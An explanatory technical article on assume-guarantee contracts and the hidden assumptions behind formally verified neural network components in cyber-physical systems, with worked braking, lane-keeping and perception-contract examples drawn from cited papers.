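# Assume-guarantee reasoning and the hidden assumptions behind verified neural components

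## What a formal guarantee about a neural component says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, nearly always with a computer's help, to establish that a system behaves as required in every case within a stated range, whereas testing covers only the cases that somebody tried. Engineers first applied verification to hardware and hand-written software. They now also apply it to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples, because these networks help steer cars, drones and aircraft, where a wrong output can injure people. Such machines, in which software controls a physical object through sensors and actuators, are called cyber-physical systems.

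A proof about a neural component is always conditional. An assumption is a condition on the world, the hardware or the model that must hold for the proof to apply, and a guarantee is a property that holds whenever the assumptions do. Some assumptions are hidden, meaning that the guarantee depends on them but either nobody has stated them or nobody checks them.

### The control loop and the safety layer

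*Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, introduces its subject with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one in front. Sensors measure the gap and the speeds. If the sensor is a camera, a perception network has to work out the gap from the pixels. A controller, which may also be a neural network, chooses an acceleration, and the actuators (engine and brakes) carry it out. The car then moves according to its laws of motion. Control engineers call the car and these laws the plant. The surroundings, such as a wet road or a braking car ahead, also affect the plant. The sensors then measure the new situation and the cycle repeats.

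To prove anything about this loop, an engineer replaces the physical parts with equations. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan distinguish a plant model, a controller model and an environment model. In their cruise-control diagram, the lead car may change its acceleration freely, and a single noise term represents the errors in the following car's speed and position sensors. The analysis does not cover any sensor error that does not fit this noise term.

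A neural safety layer is a neural network, or a filter that relies on one, meant to keep the system out of unsafe states. It usually sits between the controller and the actuators, and Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, describe adding a filter to an already trained controller as common practice. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and a mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. In a simple example from *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a drone approaches a left turn while its network still commands forward acceleration. The layer brakes instead, and the drone gets round the bend. Much of the drone's safety depended on the layer, which corrected about two fifths of the network's proposals even when the network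 had trained on the full dataset.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) gives the rule for one such filter in full. A trained network V assigns a number to every state of the system, and a number of zero or less counts as safe. At each step t the filter does the following:

- it reads the current state x and the controller's proposed action a;
- it uses the equations of motion f to compute the next state, f(x, a);
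- if V(f(x, a)) ≤ 0 it lets the action through, and otherwise it hands control to a simple backup controller.

The rule is only as good as its inputs. The state x comes from the sensors, and f is somebody's model of the machine.

### What a verifier proves

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs. It tries to prove that every input in the set yields an output with the property, or else to find a counterexample, an input in the set that breaks it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the question as

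∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where f is here the network, P picks out the inputs of interest and Q states what the output must satisfy. The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five measurements (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and recommend one of four turns or "clear of conflict". One of its standard properties is that the network never recommends "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and closing.

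Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) report more local guarantees for the same system in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. One guarantee covers a region centred on (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33), where the numbers are the five measurements after rescaling. For every input whose five differences from that centre add up to at most 0.28, the network correctly answers "clear of conflict". They proved 177 regions safe, 125 of them against any wrong answer and 52 only against particular wrong answers. The analysis gives no information about inputs outside these regions.

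A region contains far too many inputs to try one by one, so most verifiers compute bounds. They start from the range of the inputs and work out, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. This range is usually wider than the true one. For example, a toy network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1 always outputs 0. (ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.) A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets a range from 0 to 1 for each, and so a range from −1 to 1 for the difference. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 0.6. If it splits the inputs at 0.5 and repeats the calculation, each half gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5, which proves the claim. Leading verifiers combine bounds with splitting in this way, a method called branch and bound.

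Soundness and completeness describe how far to trust a verifier's answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lets a verifier return true, false or unknown. The verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. A verifier that always returned unknown would be sound but useless. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network, whereas an incomplete one only fails to certify some good networks.

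The best verifiers now solve most benchmark problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The benchmark networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. A complete verifier can in theory decide every question, but it may run out of time in practice. On six image classifiers, the same verifier had not answered 2,994 of 60,000 questions after 1,000 seconds each. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

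Soundness is primarily a property of an algorithm, and the program that implements it can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen entrants in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. These two faults are not equally serious, but the count combines them. The worst total, 955 such answers, was partly due to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. One entrant, SobolBox, is unsound by design because it searches only a sample of inputs for violations and may report that a property holds when it finds none.

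### One run of the network, or the whole machine over time

The ACAS Xu guarantees are open-loop properties because each relates one input of the network to one output. A closed-loop property concerns the whole system over time, as the network, plant, sensors and actuators interact. The developers of the verifier CORA give an example of each in their entry in the competition report. Their open-loop example is a network classifying an image correctly despite noise, and their closed-loop example is a car controlled by a network keeping a safe distance over a period of time.

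Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define the closed-loop problem by a rule for getting from one state to the next:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B·u(xₜ) + ε)·δ

Here xₜ is the state at step t, such as positions and speeds. F describes how the state changes by itself, u(xₜ) is the network's command, and B translates that command into an effect on the state. The disturbance ε may take any value in a fixed set, and δ is the length of a step. The verifier begins with the set of allowed starting states and, for each step up to a limit T, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in. The system is safe if none of these sets contains an unsafe state and every starting state leads to the goal at some step.

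This result is much stronger than an open-loop proof, and harder to get. Akinwande and his co-authors call scale the central obstacle, since current tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and equations of motion that real autonomous machines need. The result also leaves out sensors, which is easy to overlook. The network in the formula receives the true state xₜ, and the disturbance ε affects the plant's motion but not the controller's input. An engineer can add a sensor model, and *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) does so by giving the controller only a measurement of the state. This is difficult for cameras, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the real camera with a surrogate for perception. The proof must then also assume that the surrogate resembles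 the camera closely enough.

### From a model to the real system

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put this dependence into one line:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The letters x and u have new meanings in this formula. On the left, m is the model and x is the material the designers used before deployment, such as training data, calibration logs and trained networks. Ĝ is the abstract guarantee, a property proved only of the model and that material. On the right, w is the real system, e is the environment in which it operates, and G is the operational guarantee, a claim about what the real system does in that environment. The tuple (w, e, m, x) is written u, and A is the assumption that links its four parts.

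For the cruise control, Ĝ might be that the simulated gap never falls below five metres, and G that the gap between two actual cars never does. A would include that the radar errs by no more than the model allows, that the brakes slow the car as strongly as the equations predict, and that the computer responds in time. If A holds, a proof of Ĝ also establishes G. An assumption and the guarantee it supports form what engineers call a contract.

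A implies G, but G may still be true if A is false. The car may keep its distance by luck or because the designers left a margin. Li and colleagues describe an assumption in words as a necessary condition for a guarantee, but their formula, which is more accurate, makes it part of a sufficient one. A false assumption removes the reason to believe the guarantee but doesn't show that an accident will follow. Li and colleagues also require assumptions to be falsifiable, which rules out clauses such as "the environment behaves reasonably". In the 104 papers they surveyed, authors seldom stated assumptions about sensing, perception or the networks themselves.

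### Three ways a correct proof can fail to protect

**An assumption is false.** The road may be icier than the plant model allows, or the radar's error may exceed its bound. Li and colleagues give the example of a monitor whose statistical guarantee requires operating data to follow the same distribution as the calibration data. If the distribution shifts, the mathematics is still correct, but the guarantee no longer applies.

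Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step, and its output can depend on the precision and the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and unsound for the deployed one, and every verifier they tested had this weakness. Cordeiro and colleagues call this problem the implementation gap, and add that engineers convert networks into the verifiers' standard file format largely by hand, with no proof that the two versions agree.

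The plant model can also differ between the proof and the deployed system. The proof behind the Hamilton-Jacobi filter described earlier concerns a neural network that approximates the equations of motion, while the running filter uses the equations themselves. All these mismatches deserve separate treatment from false assumptions about the environment, although they could also be counted as false assumptions that the verified object matches the deployed one. An engineer can sometimes fix a mismatch by verifying the deployed version directly, but can't verify in advance that the environment, such as the weather, will behave as assumed.

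**Guarantees about the parts do not by themselves prove that the whole is safe.** Cordeiro and colleagues split the safety argument for a complete program into three steps. First, the network must satisfy a property stated in the rescaled numbers it uses. Second, the network, together with the code that converts real quantities into those numbers and back, must satisfy a matching property in real units. Third, any component with that second property must make the complete program behave as required. A network verifier proves the first step, and the other two need separate proofs.

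In the paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues, an automatic braking system must keep a car from entering a junction when the light turns red. They formalise this as the requirement that whenever the light is red, the speed reaches zero within three seconds. One component guarantees that the car stops in time if the perception network reports red. The network guarantees correct reports for images inside the regions that a verifier has proved safe. There is therefore no guarantee for a red light whose image falls outside those regions, and the authors call their evidence "conditional". The formal requirement also does not ensure that the car stays out of the junction. A car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour that brakes evenly to a stop in just under three seconds covers about 22 metres. If it was ten metres from the junction when the light changed, it meets the formal requirement but still enters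 the junction. The authors note that a practical version would need a condition on the distance to the light, which they left out for simplicity.

### Silent failure

Software can detect some broken assumptions, such as when a camera stops sending images. In a silent failure, an assumption stops holding and neither the system nor its operator receives any signal of this. Suppose the radar reports a gap of forty metres, an ordinary reading, when the true gap is fifteen. A safety filter that takes its state from the same radar computes the next state from the wrong starting point, classifies it as safe and lets the command through, just as it would if the gap really were forty metres.

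The relation between Ĝ, A and G does not include a check of A while the machine is running. Ruchkin and colleagues note that it is hard to tell during operation whether a verified guarantee still applies, partly because an assumption may not be directly observable. If the system detects in time that its guarantee has lapsed, it can switch to a backup controller, carry out a recovery manoeuvre or ask a person for help, but otherwise it keeps driving as before.

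## How contracts combine guarantees, and what happens when an assumption is false

A car or an aircraft has too many possible states to verify as a whole. Engineers using assume-guarantee reasoning instead prove something about each component under an assumption about the rest of the system, and a logical rule then combines the proofs. Researchers developed the method for ordinary programs long before applying it to neural networks.

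### From preconditions to contracts

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation

P {Q} R

which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. P is the precondition. Hoare's rule of composition joins two programs that run one after the other. If Q₁ leads from P to R₁, and Q₂ leads from R₁ to R, then the two in sequence lead from P to R. The first program supplies the second one's precondition, so the user only has to check P.

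Hoare's notation describes a program's result only if the program finishes. His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. He proves, with no precondition, that if the program ends, it gives the right quotient and a remainder smaller than y. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever, but the theorem is still true. Hoare also pointed out that a proof may depend on how a particular computer treats numbers too large for it to store, and he wanted programmers to state any such dependence as a precondition. If the program, compiler and circuits were all proved correct, he wrote, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

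Hoare's rules did not cover programs that run at the same time. A program running alone can count on a variable to keep its value until the program itself changes it, but a program that shares memory with others cannot. For processes that exchange messages, Misra and Chandy's *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981) used specifications in which a process whose assumption has held up to some step must keep its guarantee up to the next one. For shared memory, Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) gave each program a rely-condition, which describes the interference it may assume, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the interference it may cause. Owicki and Gries's earlier method proved each program separately and then checked that the proofs did not disturb one another. Jones objected that this check could expose a false assumption after people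 had done a great deal of work that depended on it.

Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985) brought the approach to temporal logic, whose formulas describe whole runs with operators such as "always" and "eventually". This suits controllers, which are meant to keep running rather than finish with a result. Benveniste and co-authors then developed a general theory of contracts for systems with physical parts, beginning with *Multiple Viewpoint Contract-Based Specification and Design* (2008). Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin explain in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) that the main change from preconditions is that assumptions and guarantees can now concern quantities that vary continuously over time, such as a car's speed throughout a stop.

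### The basic rule and the algebra behind it

The simplest rule has two premises:

- component M₁ guarantees P whenever A holds;
- component M₂ guarantees A.

It follows that M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P. The logic is easy, but choosing A is hard, because A must be strong enough to support the proof of P and weak enough for M₂ to guarantee. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this choice the main challenge of the method and say that people typically make it by hand.

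A contract (A, G) makes the two sides explicit. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, define it in terms of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of all the variables, for example every speed, distance and sensor reading during a trip. A is the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds, G is the set in which the guarantee holds, and M is the set of behaviours that the component allows. The component satisfies the contract if

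M ∩ A ⊆ G

A component satisfies the contract if every one of its behaviours that meets the assumption A also meets the guarantee G. An environment E is legal for the contract if E ⊆ A. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all behaviours outside A, does not change which components satisfy the contract. This replacement is called saturation, and the formulas below assume it has been made.

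One contract refines another if it assumes no more and promises no less:

(A₁, G₁) ≼ (A₂, G₂) if A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂

Suppose a designer needs a controller that stops the car before an obstacle when the distance sensor errs by at most 1 m. A supplier offers one that tolerates errors of up to 2 m and stops at least 0.5 m before the obstacle. The supplier's contract refines the designer's, so the designer can use any controller that satisfies the supplier's contract without examining its internal design.

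Composition gives the contract for two connected components:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The pair keeps both guarantees. The combined assumption admits every behaviour that meets both original assumptions, and every behaviour that the two guarantees rule out. Admitting the ruled-out behaviours removes assumptions that one component already guarantees for the other. In the basic rule, M₂ assumes nothing and guarantees A. A behaviour in which A fails would break M₂'s guarantee, so the combined contract doesn't need to assume A. The pair guarantees both A and P with no assumptions.

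This works only if some component guarantees the assumption. No component of a car can guarantee a dry road, so the contract for the whole car also assumes one, as does the contract for any larger system that includes the car.

### When each component assumes what the other guarantees

The basic rule combines guarantees in one direction, but in a control loop each component's guarantee depends on the other's. Suppose a camera network estimates distances to within 1 m as long as the car brakes gently, because hard braking tilts the camera. Engineers call such a bound on a perception network's output a perception contract. The controller brakes gently as long as the estimates are within 1 m. These two conditional guarantees alone don't prove that the estimates are always accurate and the braking is always gentle. Abadi and Lamport, in *Composing Specifications* (1993), call a rule for such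 cases subtle, because a component needs to behave correctly only when its environment does, and each component is part of the other's environment.

When two contracts each assume what the other guarantees, the algebra alone does not prove that both guarantees hold. Let P mean that the estimates are accurate and Q that the braking is gentle. The composition of (Q, P) and (P, Q) guarantees only that P and Q are both true or both false. A run with bad estimates and harsh braking satisfies both contracts, because each contract's assumption is false.

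Induction over time can exclude that run if the car also starts without braking and each braking command depends only on estimates from earlier steps. The first estimate is then accurate, so the next braking command is gentle, so the next estimate is accurate, and so on. Each guarantee could fail only after the other had failed, so neither ever fails. This is why Misra and Chandy required a guarantee to hold one step longer than its assumption. If the components react to each other within the same step, both guarantees can fail at once, and the induction no longer works.

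The induction also depends on the type of guarantee, because a safety property, such as "the car never enters the junction", fails at a definite step, while a liveness property, such as "the car eventually crosses the junction", does not. Suppose two cars arrive at a junction, and each guarantees that it will eventually go if the other eventually goes. If both wait for ever, neither has broken its guarantee, so there is no step at which one failed first. *Composing Specifications* therefore has to treat safety and liveness carefully in its proof rule. Păsăreanu and colleagues allow circular rules for systems with neural networks, but note that these need induction over time, over the formulas to be checked, or both.

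### Satisfying a contract when the assumption is false

Kastenbaum and colleagues write satisfaction for a single state s of the system as

s ∈ ¬A ∪ G

If A is false in s, then s belongs to this set whatever G is. If a contract requires a controller to stop the car when the sensor error is at most 1 m, the controller would still satisfy it by accelerating towards the obstacle whenever the error was 2 m. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A neural controller verified only for errors up to 1 m might behave this way without anyone intending it, and the proof would still be valid.

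A contract requires G only when its assumption holds, because a contract that required G in every environment would usually be impossible to satisfy. As Abadi and Lamport (1994) observe in *Open Systems in TLA*, no system behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough. The assumption also helps engineers and lawyers determine who is responsible for a failure, although it does not protect the people affected. For example, a supplier that guaranteed its brakes only for dry roads has not broken that guarantee when a car slides on ice.

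Contract theories include two basic checks. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues call a contract consistent if some component could satisfy it, and compatible if some environment could meet its assumption. Compatibility rules out an assumption that can never hold, such as a road that is both wet and dry, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds on a particular road at a given time. Refinement and composition can't show that either, because they operate on formulas and take no measurements. If A is false, the logic allows any behaviour and has no way to detect that A is false.

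When a contract is defined over whole behaviours, one bad reading at the end of a trip puts the entire trip outside A, so the contract formally requires nothing of the earlier part either. Misra and Chandy's step-by-step version requires the guarantee to hold at least until the assumption fails, but requires nothing afterwards. An engineer who wants the car to behave sensibly after that has to write and prove another contract with a weaker assumption, for instance one guaranteeing that the car slows down even when the sensor error is as large as 5 m.

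### A braking example

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, and its distance sensor errs by at most 1 m. The distance at which the controller must command braking has three parts:

- during the delay the car travels 20 × 0.2 = 4 m;
- while braking it travels 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m;
- the sensor may report 1 m more than the true distance.

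The controller must therefore command braking at a measured distance of 30 m. In the worst case the true distance is then 29 m, and the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle.

The sensor's contract guarantees an error of at most 1 m if the lens is clean, and the brakes' contract guarantees a deceleration of 8 m/s² after 0.2 seconds if the road is dry. The controller's contract assumes that both guarantees hold, and guarantees that the car will stop in time. Composing the contracts removes the assumptions that the sensor and brakes satisfy. The contract for the whole car still assumes a clean lens, a dry road, a speed of at most 20 m/s and a stationary obstacle that comes into view early enough.

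| Case | True distance at the braking command | Distance needed to stop | Shortfall | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 1 m too long, dry road | 29 m | 29 m | none | no impact |
| Sensor reads 5 m too long, dry road | 25 m | 29 m | 4 m | 8 m/s |
| Exact sensor, wet road allowing 5 m/s² | 30 m | 44 m | 14 m | 11.8 m/s |

If dirt on the lens caused the 5 m error, every contract is satisfied even though the car hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. The sensor's contract guarantees nothing when the lens is dirty, and the controller's guarantees nothing when the error exceeds 1 m. If the lens was clean, the sensor violated its contract, and an investigator can establish that afterwards, but the controller still received an ordinary reading of 30 m. On the wet road, the sensor works perfectly. The car could detect that it is slowing by 5 m/s² rather than 8 m/s², but only after it starts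 braking, when it has 26 m left and needs 40 m to stop.

The obvious repair is to weaken the assumptions. A controller that tolerates sensor errors of up to 5 m and a deceleration as low as 5 m/s² must command braking at 4 + 40 + 5 = 49 m. Its contract covers all three rows of the table, but the car brakes 19 m earlier on every approach, including the many on dry roads with a good sensor. The new contract also assumes that the sensor detects the obstacle at 49 m. If the old contract assumed detection only from 30 m, the new one assumes more in this respect and so does not refine the old one.

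This calculation contains the hidden assumption that the controller acts as soon as the measured distance reaches 30 m. If the sensor reports ten times a second, the car travels 2 m between readings, and the first reading below 30 m could be close to 28 m. The guarantee holds only if the 0.2 seconds include the wait for the next reading, or if the designer adds another 2 m.

### Contracts with probabilities

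A fixed bound on sensor error may be unrealistic, because a sensor is often accurate but occasionally isn't. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues therefore allow assumptions and guarantees to contain conditions of the form

Probability(μ ≤ 0) ≥ p

where μ is a quantity that depends on random noise. For the braking car, μ could be the sensor error minus 1 m, and p could be 0.99. The contract itself is still either satisfied or not, and only the conditions inside it involve chance. Algorithms translate the checks for consistency, compatibility and refinement into optimisation problems, and can also compute a controller that satisfies the contract. The applications include electric power distribution in aircraft. Because many of the probabilities have no exact formula, the algorithms use approximations that err in a known direction. A solution to the stricter version of a problem proves that the contract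 is consistent, but if that version has no solution, the question stays open.

In this logic, "always, with probability at least 0.99, the error is at most 1 m" means that each reading separately has at least a 99% chance of being within the bound, not that there is a 99% chance that all of them are. If the errors are independent and the chance is exactly 99% each time, the chance that 100 readings in a row are all within the bound is about 37%. A reader who takes 99% as the chance that a whole trip stays within the bound will be far too optimistic.

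The method also takes the random noise and linear equations of motion as given. If a camera slips in its mount and adds 5 m to every reading, the distribution shifts as described earlier, and the 99% guarantee no longer applies.

### Contracts for dynamical systems

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) adapts contracts to components with linear dynamics. The assumption restricts the input signal over time, and the guarantee relates the output signal to the input. A guarantee can therefore require the output to follow the input to within a shrinking error, which a fixed set of safe outputs can't express. The contracts don't mention the component's internal state, so engineers can write them before choosing a particular sensor or controller.

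The check works by induction, testing whether a system that has kept its guarantee up to step n could break it at step n + 1. It finds the worst case by solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints, which computers solve quickly), and a small number of these programs covers all future steps. Sharf and colleagues treat composition only for chains in which one component feeds the next, so their result does not cover the circular cases above.

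In their example, one car follows another and must keep a headway of two seconds. If the follower has position p₁ and speed v₁, and the leader has position p₂, the guarantee is p₂ − p₁ − 2v₁ ≥ 0. The leader may accelerate or brake at up to 9.8 m/s². Solving two linear programs proves that the follower's control law keeps the headway forever.

However, the programs don't limit the follower's acceleration, and the proof depends on there being no limit. Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a stationary leader. This starting state is allowed because the headway is exactly two seconds. The published control law commands a deceleration of 16 m/s², twice what the brakes in the earlier example can deliver. If the car manages only 8 m/s², after the first step of 0.1 seconds the gap is 57 m and the required headway is 58.4 m. The guarantee has failed even though the leader did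 nothing unusual. Sharf and colleagues present the case as a simulation example of their method, not as a design for a real car, so this is not a flaw in the theorem. But it shows that a correct proof can depend on an assumption about actuators that the contract doesn't state.

### A machine-checked theory

An error in the contract operations themselves would affect every proof that used them. Kastenbaum and colleagues formalised the theory in Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They proved, among other things, that saturation preserves a contract's meaning and that the set formula for refinement has the intended meaning. If one contract refines another, every component that satisfies the first satisfies the second, and every environment that suits the second suits the first.

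An error in their paper is a small example of why this kind of checking is useful. Conjunction combines two contracts that the same component must satisfy, for instance one about speed and one about correctness. The paper's introductory overview swaps union and intersection in its definition of conjunction. The Coq version correctly gives (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂). The theorem proved for that version would be false for the printed one, so Coq would have rejected a proof of it.

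The theory works with any logic that supplies the necessary set operations. Kastenbaum and colleagues demonstrate it with simple propositional logic and leave logics for continuous motion to later work. The engineer still has to choose A and G. Coq can confirm that the rules combine contracts correctly, but that proof doesn't cover the sensor or the road.

### Computing the contract of a whole system

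With many earlier tools for temporal contracts, the designer proposes a contract for the whole system and the tool checks it. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, compute the system's contract from the contracts of its parts. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic whose conditions describe what is true at the start, what is always true, and what happens infinitely often. Their software can also compute a quotient, the contract that a missing component must satisfy for the completed system to meet a given target.

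The difficult step is removing internal variables, such as the signals between two components, from the final contract. An exact result may not fit the GR(1) form, so the software uses a safe approximation, which may require more of the environment than necessary or guarantee less than the system delivers. In tests on random problems, 16,000 comparisons with exact answers found no unsound results. Excluding trivial cases, the software found the exact answer in 35.3% of problems when computing a requirement and 78.6% when computing a guarantee.

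Narter and colleagues apply the method to emergency braking. A supervisor chooses speed commands from the distance to an obstacle, and a vehicle carries them out to within 0.5 m/s. Distances up to 10 m count as urgent, those from 10 to 15 m call for a warning, and anything above 15 m is clear. At 16 m the supervisor may command as little as 1.6 m/s, but the vehicle's contract covers only driving commands of at least 2 m/s. This conflict appears only when the contracts are combined, and the computed composition resolves it by adding the assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever the road is clear.

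The calculation is useful because it states an assumption that was hidden. The assumption is also more demanding than it looks. Every distance above 15 m counts as clear, so the distance must never lie between 15 and 20 m. A lead car that stays 25 m ahead meets this condition, but a stationary obstacle does not. The car keeps moving toward the obstacle at 1.5 m/s or more while the road is clear. It cannot skip the excluded range, because the model advances in one-second steps and, by its own bounds, a car at least 20 m from the obstacle is still at least 15.5 m away one step later. The guarantee therefore lapses during an ordinary approach.

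The software can't detect this, because the contracts treat the obstacle's distance as an outside input that the car's motion does not affect. A designer who reads the computed assumption can notice the problem, and might extend the warning zone to 20 m. The example has no term for sensor error either. It calculates the predicted clearance from the measured distance, so a reading that is 5 m too long makes the predicted clearance 5 m too long.

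## Proofs that replace the perception network with a bound on its errors

The braking example assumed that the distance sensor errs by at most 1 m. If the sensor is a camera with a neural network behind it, someone has to find such a bound and show that the network stays within it. Verifying the network directly rarely works.

### Why a camera network resists direct proof

For the ACAS Xu networks, an engineer can write down the set of inputs and the property that a verifier needs, but a camera network has no such specification. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) observes that it is easy to say that a car must stay in its lane, but hard to define a lane by thresholds on pixel brightness. Developers train networks on labelled pictures because they have no written rule to program.

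The set of inputs is just as hard to describe. The camera on a car one metre left of the lane centre can record many different images, depending on the light, the road surface and the lane markings. No formula gives the image from the car's position, and nobody has a complete list of the conditions that matter. The images are also large. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways, receives colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, whereas an ACAS Xu network receives five numbers.

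Many verification methods therefore check only whether small changes to the pixels of a given image alter the output. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that real disturbances are different. A slight turn of the camera, for example, changes a great many pixels together. They construct a mapping from states to images that a verifier can bound, so that a proof can cover such geometric changes, though glare or rain would need a separate model.

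### Conformance and correctness

Perception contracts avoid modelling the image at all. A contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of readings that the camera and network may return in that state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state two conditions, which in slightly expanded notation are:

- conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every state x in R and every environment e in E;
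- correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every state x in R and every reading y in M(x).

Here h is the camera and network together, g is the controller, f gives the next state, and R is a set of safe states. E is the range of environments the contract covers, such as particular kinds of weather and light. Conformance means the real perception system never returns a reading outside the permitted set. Correctness means no permitted reading can make the controller take the system out of R.

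If both conditions hold and the system starts in R, it stays in R. The proof uses the same induction over time that resolved the circular contracts in the previous section. Conformance has to hold only for states in R, and correctness keeps the system in R.

A made-up example shows what M looks like. Let d be a car's distance in metres to the right of the lane centre, let y be the network's reading of d, and suppose the controller moves the car to d − y/2 at the next step. R contains all positions within 1 m of the centre, so the permitted readings are those between 2d − 2 and 2d + 2. At the centre, the reading may be wrong by 2 m in either direction. At the right-hand edge, where d is 1, it may be anything from 0 to 4. A reading of −0.5 there would make the car steer further right, to 1.25 m. The reading at the edge may exaggerate the car's offset by up to 3 m but must not put the car on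 the wrong side of the centre, and a single limit on the size of the error can't express this.

Existing tools can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the equations of motion. Researchers usually test conformance on data because it involves h, and therefore all the difficulties of the camera.

### Contracts derived from the safety requirement

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues make correctness hold by construction and then measure conformance. Their main case is a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings. They divide the car's possible positions and headings into cells, and proceed as follows in each one:

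1. Linear regression on simulated images finds the reading that the network typically gives for each true value, including any systematic bias.
2. An optimiser finds how far a reading can stray from that typical value before the controller breaks the safety requirement.
3. The contract permits every reading within that distance.

They inserted the contract into C code for the controller and the car's motion, and verified the combination with CBMC, which checks C code exhaustively. They then counted how many of the network's actual readings fell inside the contract. With the finest division into cells, the share was above 90% in several cells. The share rose when they tested only on two-lane roads instead of three types of road, because the network's readings varied less.

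In other cells, including those around the lane centre, few readings conformed. The proof required the tracking error never to increase, and a car with no error can meet that requirement only if its perception is perfect. In the made-up example, the same requirement would permit only a reading of 0 at the centre. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a car centred in its lane and pointing straight ahead is in no danger. That is reasonable as engineering, but the proof doesn't cover those states, and including them would take a looser requirement.

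They obtained similar results for a farm robot that drives between rows of crops and hits the corn if it strays more than 0.228 m from the middle. They also warn against reading the conformance rate as the probability that the system is safe, because the rate is measured on images sampled evenly across a simulator's states and environments, and a real car doesn't meet conditions in those proportions.

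### Contracts learned from data

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, work in the opposite direction. They fit a contract that most of the data satisfy, then check whether it is tight enough for safety. If it isn't, their algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes some of the environments and fits the contract again. It returns either a contract and a set of environments for which correctness holds, or a counterexample.

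The first system lands an aircraft using a camera. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angles. The approach begins 2.3 km out at a height of 120 m, and the aircraft must stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes. The environments vary in ambient light strength and sun angle. After 12 rounds, the algorithm proved the system correct for part of this range, with 92.4% of the sampled readings inside the contract.

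It removed environments with very dim or very bright light, but also a region of nearly normal ambient light in which glare from the sun washed out the runway. It kept some dim conditions in which the sun made up for the lack of ambient light. An engineer who wrote the operating domain by hand would probably have chosen a simple range of brightness and missed both exceptions.

The second system flies a drone through a series of gates in a simulator that renders realistic images of a laboratory. Its perception was so sensitive to fog and darkness that the conformance target was only 70%, and the final contract reached 72.4%.

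| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance on the data used to build the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
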